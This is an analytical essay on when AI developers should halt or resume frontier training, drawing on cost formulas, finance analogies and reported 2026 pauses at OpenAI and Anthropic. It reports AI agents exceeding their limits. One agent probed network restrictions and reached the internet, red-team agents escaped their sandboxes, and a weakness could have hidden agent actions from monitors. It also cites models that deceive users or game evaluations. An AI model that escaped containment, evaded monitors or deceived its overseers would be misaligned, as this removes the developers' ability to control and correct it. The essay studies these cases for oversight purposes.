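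A shared fault can also hide danger. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, and the company then looked for similar cases. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found an error in some reviews of alerts. When an agent had not obtained the information it wanted, reviewers wrongly inferred that its attempt to get outside had failed, although its requests had left the isolated environment. Repeating those reviews with the same reasoning would have given the same wrong answer.

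### When a wait pays

Suppose a model has just failed a test, and the developer can either halt at once or investigate while the activity continues. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that a dangerous model would be expected to do during the wait, F the cost of a false halt, and r the share of false halts that the wait would avoid. If the investigation never clears a dangerous model, waiting is better than halting at once when:

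pH < (1 − p)rF

The left side is the expected harm during the wait, and the right side is the expected loss from the false halts that the wait avoids. If one model in ten is dangerous, a failed reading in the example above raises p to one in three. A wait that cleared every safe model would then be worthwhile if H were less than twice F.

Real investigations sometimes clear dangerous models. If m is the share of dangerous models that the wait wrongly clears, and M the harm from a missed halt, the condition becomes:

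p(H + mM) < (1 − p)rF

This extra term can reverse the decision. Suppose a missed halt does 20 times as much harm as a false one, and the developer takes two more readings after the first failure and then makes a final decision. It could use them in two ways:

- **Halt only if both fail.** This spares 96% of safe models but clears 19% of dangerous ones. The wait doesn't pay even if a dangerous model does no harm during it.
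- **Continue only if both pass.** This spares 64% of safe models and clears 1% of dangerous ones. The wait pays as long as H is less than about 1.1 times F.

Given these consequences, requiring three failures in a row before a final decision is too demanding. The developer does better to halt after the first failure unless the model then passes twice.

H depends on what the model can do during the wait. A model that answers questions in a closed test environment may do little harm in a day, but one that could copy itself to an outside computer might do all its damage in the first minute. The developer can lower H by reducing the activity's scale, or bring it close to zero by suspending the activity.

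Suspending the activity during a wait is itself a short halt, and the delay costs the developer D. Suspension is better than letting the activity run when pH > (1 − p)D, which is the earlier expected-cost rule with D in place of the cost of a full false halt. If a two-day suspension costs 2% as much as a false halt, and H equals F, suspension is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 2%. A one-in-three chance of danger after a failed reading is well above that threshold.

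If the developer suspends the activity and the investigation is reliable, waiting is better than an immediate lasting halt whenever D is less than rF. This condition doesn't depend on the probability of danger, because a dangerous model does no harm during the wait and the developer halts it for good afterwards.

Suspending the model's work can make a fault harder to diagnose. If the fault appears only when the model uses certain tools in real work, it can't appear again while that work is suspended. Staff then have to reproduce the conditions in isolation, and the model may recognise the reproduction as a test.

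### Grace periods in models of bankruptcy

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies that run into debt. In the simplest models, a firm's creditors liquidate it as soon as its value falls to a set boundary. American bankruptcy law also offers Chapter 11, which makes creditors wait while the firm keeps operating and reorganises.

In 2004, Pascal François and Erwan Morellec built such a grace period into a model of corporate debt. A firm defaults when its value falls below the boundary, but liquidation follows only if the value stays below it for a set time. The clock restarts whenever the value climbs back above the boundary. This works like a persistence rule that checks the firm continuously.

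A longer grace period gives more firms time to recover, but fewer recover in each extra month. Suppose a firm's value is 10% below the boundary and fluctuates by about 20% a year, with no trend. Its chance of getting back to the boundary is about 46% within six months, 60% within a year and 71% within two years. Many firms that recover will soon fall below the boundary again, just as a model can pass one evaluation and fail the next.

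François and Morellec found that the grace period also changes when firms default. Shareholders can use the time to negotiate lower debt payments, which makes default more attractive to them. The longer the period, the earlier they default, and lenders charge higher interest to make up for it.

Mark Broadie, Mikhail Chernov and Suresh Sundaresan added a second, lower boundary in 2007. A firm that falls to it is liquidated immediately, even if some of its grace period remains. They found that reorganisation can benefit both shareholders and lenders when it is timed to maximise the value of the whole firm. When shareholders control the timing, they take most of the benefit at the lenders' expense. Lenders can prevent this by taking control of the decision.

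An AI developer could copy the second boundary by naming results so serious that no grace period applies. The finding about control is also relevant, because a developer that runs its own investigation gains from continuing, while outsiders bear much of the harm if it wrongly clears an AI model. But these financial models offer little guidance on how long an AI developer should wait, because they assume that everyone can see the firm's value exactly and that a recovery is a real change in that value. A safety evaluation is a noisy measurement of an AI model that may not have changed.

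### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets an activity keep running while staff check whether a top-priority alert is false. The rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, a related monitoring requirement has also covered all other use of Astra with tools.

Before staff receive an alert, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects an activity, so a dangerous one could run for about an hour before anyone is expected to pause it. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

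Half an hour may be enough to find out whether an agent really crossed a security boundary or the detector misread a permitted action, but it is rarely enough to find out why the agent did it or whether it would do so again. The model's written reasoning can also mislead reviewers, because it doesn't always reflect the model's real motives, according to research from Anthropic and others mentioned in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

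The incident on 20 September showed that practice can depart far from a short limit. OpenAI had asked the agent to find obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, the agent probed the network restrictions and found a gap. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent first sent an outside chatbot a simple question about France, then 18 more requests for help with its task.

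*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an alert that went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query. An employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If harm had built up at a steady rate, that delay would have caused five times as much harm as a 30-minute wait. A developer assessing whether a running wait is worthwhile should therefore calculate H over the time it actually takes to stop the activity.

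The 30-minute limit also applies only to alerts with the highest priority. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring found similar cases but did not give all of them the severity rating the company expected. If a breach is rated too low, it could continue without the 30-minute limit ever applying.

OpenAI then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This longer pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for other gaps. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved. In effect, it treated the network gap as a temporary fault it could repair and the model as a lasting failure.

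### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90

Anthropic announced a different kind of wait on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work can continue during that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the wait an experiment and said it may get longer. A few weeks earlier, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

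*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, among five principles for a federal law. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next one immediately. The wait suspends one activity, mainly to slow recursive self-improvement. It is not a grace period in the usual sense, because it starts when training ends, whether or not a test has gone badly.

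A longer wait gives testers more time to find problems. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 30 chance of appearing each day, and staff always notice it. The table shows the chance that it appears at least once during the wait. It also shows the highest daily rate of such faults that can't be ruled out, at 95% confidence, if none appear during the wait. The last row is for a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

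| Length of the wait | Chance that the fault appears | Daily rate that a clean wait can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 38% | 19% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 87% | 4.9% |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 95% | 3.3% |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | over 99.9% | 1.1% |

A 60-day wait would reveal most faults of this kind, while two weeks would miss most of them. But the calculation applies only if the model does work in which the fault can appear. A model that would sabotage research only when helping to build its successor could not do so during a wait that bars it from that research. Staff would have to test for this behaviour with realistic imitations of capability research.

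The delay may set the company back less than its length suggests. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Without any AI help, researchers would therefore lose roughly a week of progress over 14 days and about a month and a half over 90 days. They can still use older models, so the actual loss should be smaller.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train the next model to serve its own goals. The public would also probably get access to new models before companies used them for internal research. The rule would matter most if self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who expect slow progress would have less reason to oppose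 it.

All three lengths of grace period would be hard to enforce, because auditors would have to look at a model's work and decide whether it counts as capability research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself where safety work ends and capability work begins, with nobody watching during the 14 days. This is a serious weakness, since much research serves both purposes.

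The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complex or too easy to abuse. It also suggests setting aside a minimum share of computing power for safety research that companies have to publish. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the full cost and, by publishing, give the results to its competitors.

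Outside evaluators could check what a company does during a grace period if they had enough access. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. But the blogger thezvi argues that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory tests will have much force, because it is unclear what would make a company act on the results.

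A wait with a fixed end date has the same problem if a bad result on the last day doesn't extend it. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should withdraw the model and wait until it has good safeguards. Amodei's legal wait would partly allow for this, since a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that this makes the regulator a single point of failure, and that rules for the largest developers would let them shape the law and shut out newcomers.

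Another objection is that American delays would let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. It concludes that restrictions on using AI for AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying public releases would shrink it less, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from. Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts research inside the company and doesn't itself delay release, so a competitor could study a newly released model while the company that built it was still waiting to use it for capability research.

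## Leverage and exposure: surviving a bad result

A developer can wait out a bad result only if the model does little harm in the meantime and the company can afford the delay. The harm depends on exposure, how much damage the model could do at that moment. How long the company can wait depends on its leverage, the size of its commitments relative to its reserves. Investors face similar problems, and the mathematics is easiest to see there.

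### How borrowing turns noise into closure

Suppose an investment has an expected return of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%. An investor decides to sell for good if she ever loses 20% of the money she started with. If she uses only her own money, she has a 31% chance of eventually hitting that limit. Borrowing enough to double her stake raises the chance to 62%, and tripling it raises it to 79%.

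The formula behind these figures is:

chance of eventual closure = (1 − d)^(2μ/(Lσ²) − 1)

Here d is the loss limit, μ the expected return, σ the volatility and L the leverage, which is the amount she has invested divided by her own money. Leverage multiplies the expected return by L and the variance by L². Volatility also slows compound growth, since a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves her 1% poorer. The logarithm of her wealth therefore rises by an average of Lμ − L²σ²/2 a year. The probability that a random path with upward drift m and variance v per year ever falls a distance a below its start is e^(−2ma/v). Substituting Lμ − L²σ²/2 for m, L²σ² for v and −ln(1 − d) for a gives the formula. Without borrowing, the exponent is 2 × 0.08/0.0256 − 1 = 5.25, so her probability of ever reaching the loss limit is 0.8^5.25, or 0.31.

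| | No borrowing | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of closure in the first year | 9% | 37% | 56% |
| Chance of eventual closure | 31% | 62% | 79% |
| Typical yearly growth if she never closes | 7.0% | 11.5% | 13.3% |

The investment is sound in all three cases, and without the loss limit the investor with triple leverage would typically end up richest. With the limit, higher leverage makes an ordinary run of bad luck more likely to end the investment.

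Higher leverage also makes the loss limit a poorer test of the investment. If the expected return were zero, she would eventually lose 20% at any level of leverage, so the limit closes every worthless investment. It also closes 31% of sound ones without borrowing and 79% at triple leverage, so a closure at that level is weak evidence that the investment was worthless.

The formula assumes that returns are independent, follow a bell curve with a constant average and spread, and never jump. It also assumes that she monitors continuously, keeps her leverage fixed and pays no interest. With 4% interest, the chance of closure rises to 74% at double leverage and 92% at triple. If she measures the 20% fall from her highest value so far, closure is eventually certain, after an average of about three years without borrowing and less than three months at triple leverage.

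### Shrinking instead of stopping

An investor can avoid closure by reducing her stake as she gets closer to the limit. Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, considered someone who never wants to lose more than a fixed percentage of her highest wealth so far. They showed that, under a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, she should keep her risky investment in proportion to her surplus, the amount by which her wealth exceeds the floor. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives the version for an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth:

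share of wealth to invest = K × (1 − λm/w)

K is the share she would invest without a limit, λ is the fraction of her peak wealth that she insists on keeping, m is that peak, and w is her current wealth. In the example, K = μ/σ² = 3.125 and λ = 0.8. The table follows her through a loss and a recovery.

| Wealth | Highest so far | Floor | Surplus | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 62.5 |
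| 90 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 31.3 |
| 82 | 100 | 80 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 90 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 31.3 |
| 110 | 110 | 88 | 22 | 68.8 |

If she adjusts continuously, she never reaches the floor, and good results restore what she lost to bad ones. But her money grows slowly, typically by about 2.5% a year. Recovery is also slow, because a small stake earns little. She needs five and a half years on average to get from 90 back to 100, compared with about a year and a half for an unleveraged investor who leaves her money where it is.

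The strategy is vulnerable to sudden losses. She always has 3.125 times her surplus invested, so a 32% fall between two adjustments takes her to the floor, however small her stake has become. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, proved that the strategy also loses its growth advantage when she can adjust only at intervals. *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) looks for policies that stay within the limit on every path of returns the investor considers possible. To use one, she has to know how large a loss a single step can bring.

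### Debt as discipline

Some economists think debt can do good by forcing projects to close. In 1986, Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good investments tend to spend the rest on bad ones. His main example was the oil industry, which kept paying for exploration that earned less than it cost. Managers can break a promise to pay dividends, but lenders can take a company to court if it misses a payment. Debt therefore makes managers give up cash they might have wasted.

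The investment example partly supports Jensen. An investor with a worthless investment takes 17 years on average to lose 20% without borrowing, and about two years at triple leverage. The faster loss benefits someone who mainly fears pouring money into a failure. Jensen thought this benefit mattered less for fast-growing companies with many profitable projects and no spare cash.

Debt has a more basic flaw as a way to discipline AI developers on safety. Lenders care whether a project earns money, and a dangerous model may earn a lot. A developer in debt therefore has more reason to abandon a safe model that nobody buys than a dangerous one that sells well.

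### Cutting what a model can damage

Grossman and Zhou's proof concerns money in an account, so the graded rule applies to AI only by analogy. A developer can still reduce a model's exposure in steps as the results get worse, by running it at a smaller scale or giving it fewer permissions, tools or users.

The expected-cost rule shows when this works. Suppose, as before, that a missed halt does 20 times as much harm as a false one, and that cutting off a model's internet access would remove 90% of the possible harm but only 20% of the model's usefulness. If the chance of danger is 10%, and a false halt counts as 1, the expected cost is 2 for continuing unchanged, 0.9 for a full halt and 0.38 for cutting off internet access. The developer should cut off access once the chance of danger passes 1.1% and halt the model entirely once it passes 29%. If the only options were to continue unchanged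 or halt entirely, the developer should halt at 4.8%.

A restriction that removed half the harm and half the usefulness would never be the best choice in this calculation. Partial halts are worthwhile when a few permissions account for most of the danger, or when the restricted work produces evidence the developer needs, as OpenAI's smaller training runs did in August.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mostly removed permissions. It describes network controls designed to keep one compromised task or service from reaching the internet or other internal networks on its own. It also reduced standing privileges, the access rights that accounts always have. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so the work that could help end the halt resumed early. Even so, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

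A developer can also release a model in stages, which amounts to a partial halt of the release. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it planned to give the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considered risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the limits also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. Its monitoring could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. These are small false halts that mostly affect users.

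Restricted use also produces less evidence. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, testers who run 3,000 tasks have a 26% chance of seeing it, while users who run 30,000 have a 95% chance. Caution slows the recovery, as it does for the investor with a small stake. A clean record under tight restrictions is also weak evidence of how the model would behave without them.

The investor can restore her stake when her wealth recovers, but after a bad capability result, the developer can safely restore exposure only by improving its safeguards. Harm also doesn't always fall in proportion to exposure. Cutting the number of users by 90% may prevent most misuse, but it hardly reduces the damage a single stolen copy could do.

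The analogy fails completely when the possible harm has no limit. If an investment could lose its whole value overnight, the investor could safely put in only her surplus, which is 20 at the start of the example. If her losses could be unlimited, the only safe amount would be zero. A developer that fears a catastrophe of this kind can't make an activity safe by doing only a little of it, unless that restriction blocks the route to the catastrophe.

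### The developer's own commitments

Leverage concerns the developer's finances and competitive position, regardless of what the model can do. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are unusually detailed. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that by 2 November the company had signed contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, almost all for data centres and chips. That was nearly seven times the $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

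About $213.8 billion of the total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits. Earlier reports gave $518 billion and $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that those two figures use different definitions. The ratio of seven is not the L in the investment formula, because the payments run until 2045 and Anthropic expects to make most of them from future revenue.

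The payments due soon are a better guide to how long Anthropic could afford to halt. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, or $1.3 billion a week. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, which is also roughly $1.3 billion a week. If Anthropic earned nothing and had no other costs, its reserves would cover these payments for almost two years. But $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, so the average rises to about $2.2 billion a week after the first year. A halt that Anthropic could easily afford now might be much harder to afford in 2029 if its revenue doesn't keep growing.

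Anthropic owes most of this money whether it halts or not. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of the earlier total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A halt becomes expensive when it delays the revenue needed to cover these payments. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.

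Some contracts could make a setback worse. Anthropic may pay part of its lease costs by issuing up to $42 billion in notes to the chip company Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the notes' interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would add almost $1.7 billion a year. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others, force early repayment of debt and threaten access to computing power. A long halt could therefore set off further losses, much as a leveraged investor's losses can lead lenders to close her position.

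The cost of a halt depends on which activity stops. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers took less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and says customers want more than it can supply. If it halted a training run, it could probably offset part of the cost by using some of the freed capacity to serve paying customers. Halting a release would not provide this offset. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. Even a training halt would therefore reduce sales eventually.

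Halting development shortens a developer's lead over its competitors. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls this "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would still be ahead after two six-week delays but not after a third. Each delay would shorten the lead by less if rivals halted too.

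### Why leverage leads to too few halts

In the investment example, leverage caused too many closures of sound investments. For AI developers, it is more likely to cause too few halts, because the developer usually decides for itself whether to halt. Under the expected-cost rule, with invented numbers, if a developer's commitments make a false halt five times as costly to the company, the cutoff rises from 4.8% to 20%. If the company also bears only a tenth of the harm from a missed halt, the cutoff rises to 71%.

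Companies bear only part of such harm. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, while the damage to everyone else could be far greater. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A rule that minimises the developer's own losses would therefore set the halt threshold much too high for the public.

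Promises to investors add to the pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it won't slow down on its own. On that reading, halting the research would interrupt the company's main business plan. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, expected market pressure to help determine how long safety efforts would last, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

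Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a company with large commitments can still halt. But the delay came before the company's stock market listing, and thezvi points out that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with thin reserves and a rival about to overtake it.

A developer can reduce this pressure before any test goes badly by keeping more cash, asking lenders to exempt safety halts from revenue conditions, or signing contracts it can cancel. According to Infobae, Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice from March. That notice period is more than twice as long as the six-week delay, so the right to cancel would help only in a long halt, and the company would still need cash to get through a short one.

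## How halts end, and what happened in 2026

A developer with enough cash can sit out a halt, but it still has to decide when to end it. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work for safety reasons in 2026, and their decisions show what evidence developers accept before resuming.

### The halts in order

On 20 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran programs in isolated containers during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its research work item by item to decide what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find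 weaknesses, and extended the monitoring.

The Astra restrictions of 7 August began with an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The restrictions had no single end date because each activity could resume once it met the stricter security standard. Many were still paused on 18 August. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one benchmark, the model had found and used two previously unknown software flaws. By the company's later judgement, the August halt was therefore correct. OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release.

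OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 18 August, the company said it was using smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. When it reported the restart two weeks later, it said new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI did not say in either announcement what result would have kept the run on hold. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

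Reports differ on when the next halt began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the agent's escape to the internet on 2 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's incident report at length, gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company stopped the affected run before deciding on the wider pause, so most of the work stopped for less than 11 days.

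OpenAI had promised to attack its own systems again before ending that pause. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the research environments. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the weaknesses, tightened network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than finding no route at all. The promise required only that OpenAI run the attacks, so the company could keep it even though some attacks succeeded. A stricter condition would have required another round of attacks after the repairs, with no escapes.

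On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. She described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model.

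Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was a normal product decision because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat a misaligned model that customers wanted.

OpenAI also halted employees' access to a model it had trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains that limited internal use had revealed failures that the existing tests missed. The company built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions. To check the monitoring, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. In one, the model tried and failed to get into other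 employees' computing environments. OpenAI then restored limited access.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the decision was independent of any safety incident. Anthropic's stock market filing also disclosed a month-long training pause, Hindustan Times reported. The table lists the other halts.

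| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Incident (Hugging Face attack) | From July; work resumed in stages | Stronger isolation, checked for each kind of work |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Incident (the same attack) | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
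| OpenAI: Astra activities with weak security | Evaluation | From 7 August; no single end date | Each activity's move to a secure environment |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Precaution | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Incident (agent reached the internet) | 20 September to 1 October | Simulated attacks, then repairs |
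| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Evaluation | Permanent for this version | Nothing; a later model is to replace it |
| OpenAI: employees' access to a long-running model | Incident (failures during internal use) | Until OpenAI had added safeguards | Replay of earlier failures |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks, until January | Planned work on security and alignment |

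Of these eight halts, four followed incidents, two followed evaluation results and two were precautions. The halt to the large training run counts as a precaution because the model it was meant to produce didn't exist yet and so couldn't have failed a test. The count probably understates the role of evaluations, because a developer can drop a model after a bad test without telling anyone, while a break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet. OpenAI published no cutoff score for either halt that an evaluation triggered.

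The developer itself decided when each halt could end.

### Why the restart line should be stricter

A model that has crossed a halt threshold is more likely to be dangerous than an untested one, so it should need a better result to restart than it originally needed to continue. The precise test from the section on costs shows how much better. In that test, safe models average 0, dangerous ones average 2, and the developer halts at any score above 0.60.

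Of 1,000 models, 247 safe ones and 92 dangerous ones cross that line. The chance that a halted model is dangerous is therefore 92/339, or 27%, up from 10% before the test. With 27% as the starting estimate, the formula for the best threshold gives 0.00 instead of 0.60. If the developer retested all the halted models once, about seven of the 92 dangerous models would restart with the line at 0.60, compared with about two at 0.00. But the stricter line would also hold back half of the 247 safe models instead of 27%.

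The developer can do better by using the first score itself. The evidence from two independent scores, x₁ and x₂, adds up, and restarting is the cheaper choice when:

x₁ + x₂ < 1.60

A model that first scored 1.2 has to score below 0.40 on the retest, and one that first scored 2.0 has to score below −0.40. A model that first scored only 0.70 has to score below 0.90, which is looser than the original threshold, because a result that barely crosses the threshold is weak evidence of danger and an average second result can outweigh it. About two-thirds of the halted models score above 1.0 the first time, and for them the restart threshold is stricter than the original.

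This calculation assumes that the model hasn't changed and that the two tests have independent errors. In practice, a developer usually changes something during a halt and may then reuse the test that caused it. For example, OpenAI replayed the long-running model's failures after using them to design the safeguards. The replay was therefore a good check that the repair worked on known cases, but a poor guide to failures nobody had seen yet.

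### Retesting until a pass

If a developer can repeat a test as often as it likes and restart after the first pass, it has no real halt threshold. In the grace period example, a dangerous model fails nine readings in ten. It has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five retests, 65% in ten and 90% in 22. On average, the halt lasts ten tests.

A developer can retest a model without fooling itself if it keeps every result in the calculation instead of discarding the failures. After ten failures and one pass, a dangerous model is still more than 400,000 times as likely as a safe one to produce the full record.

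Repairs complicate this, because old failures are weaker evidence about a model that has since changed. Suppose each attempted repair has a one-in-five chance of making the model safe, and that a safe model passes a test 80% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. Out of 100 repaired versions, 20 are safe and 16 of those pass, while 80 are still dangerous and 8 of those pass. A third of the versions that pass are still dangerous. If only one repair in 20 works, the share rises to 70%. A repair is less likely to work when the developer doesn't understand the fault well, so a pass after it is more likely to be luck.

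Requiring more passes helps a lot. If repairs work one time in five, requiring two independent passes instead of one reduces the dangerous share from a third to 6%, and three passes reduce it to under 1%.

Retests do no harm if the developer limits their number in advance and tightens the line to match. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of restarting a dangerous model. In the precise test, it can allow one retest with the line at 0.36, which a safe model passes 64% of the time, or five retests with the line at −0.33. With five, a dangerous model has a 1% chance of passing each retest, so the total stays at about 5%, but a safe model has a 90% chance of passing at least once. The extra retests help safe models because each adds information, provided it uses new tasks.

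### Safety cases

A test score can't cover everything that has to go right before a large training run resumes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to developing AI systems as well as releasing them, and counts training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development.

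In a safety case, the developer states a main claim, such as that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company, then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. This makes it easier to see what has to change after a failure. OpenAI had such an argument for the run that went wrong in September. According to Business Standard, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the run didn't stop automatically when the alert came. OpenAI therefore had to repair both the network and the shutdown system, and it added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the escape.

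The developer can easily overrate a safety case that relies on several layers of protection. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping its sandbox, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.1%. But if an agent clever enough to escape can also switch off the monitoring, the chance is close to 1%. This is a realistic worry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors.

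In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. The proposal, which thezvi summarises, has three main parts:

- **Technical safeguards.** Staff review the training data and the programs that grade the model, and study earlier runs. They measure alignment with fixed tests, worst-case stress tests and checks for whether the model recognises or games its evaluations. They also avoid training on the model's written reasoning, contain the model and monitor it.
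- **Decisions.** Before a run starts, staff write down how it could go wrong and record their disagreements. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve it. OpenAI must be able to pause the run or return to an earlier version of the model.
- **Incidents.** More serious misalignment leads to a response from more senior staff. The company investigates the root cause and later publishes what happened.

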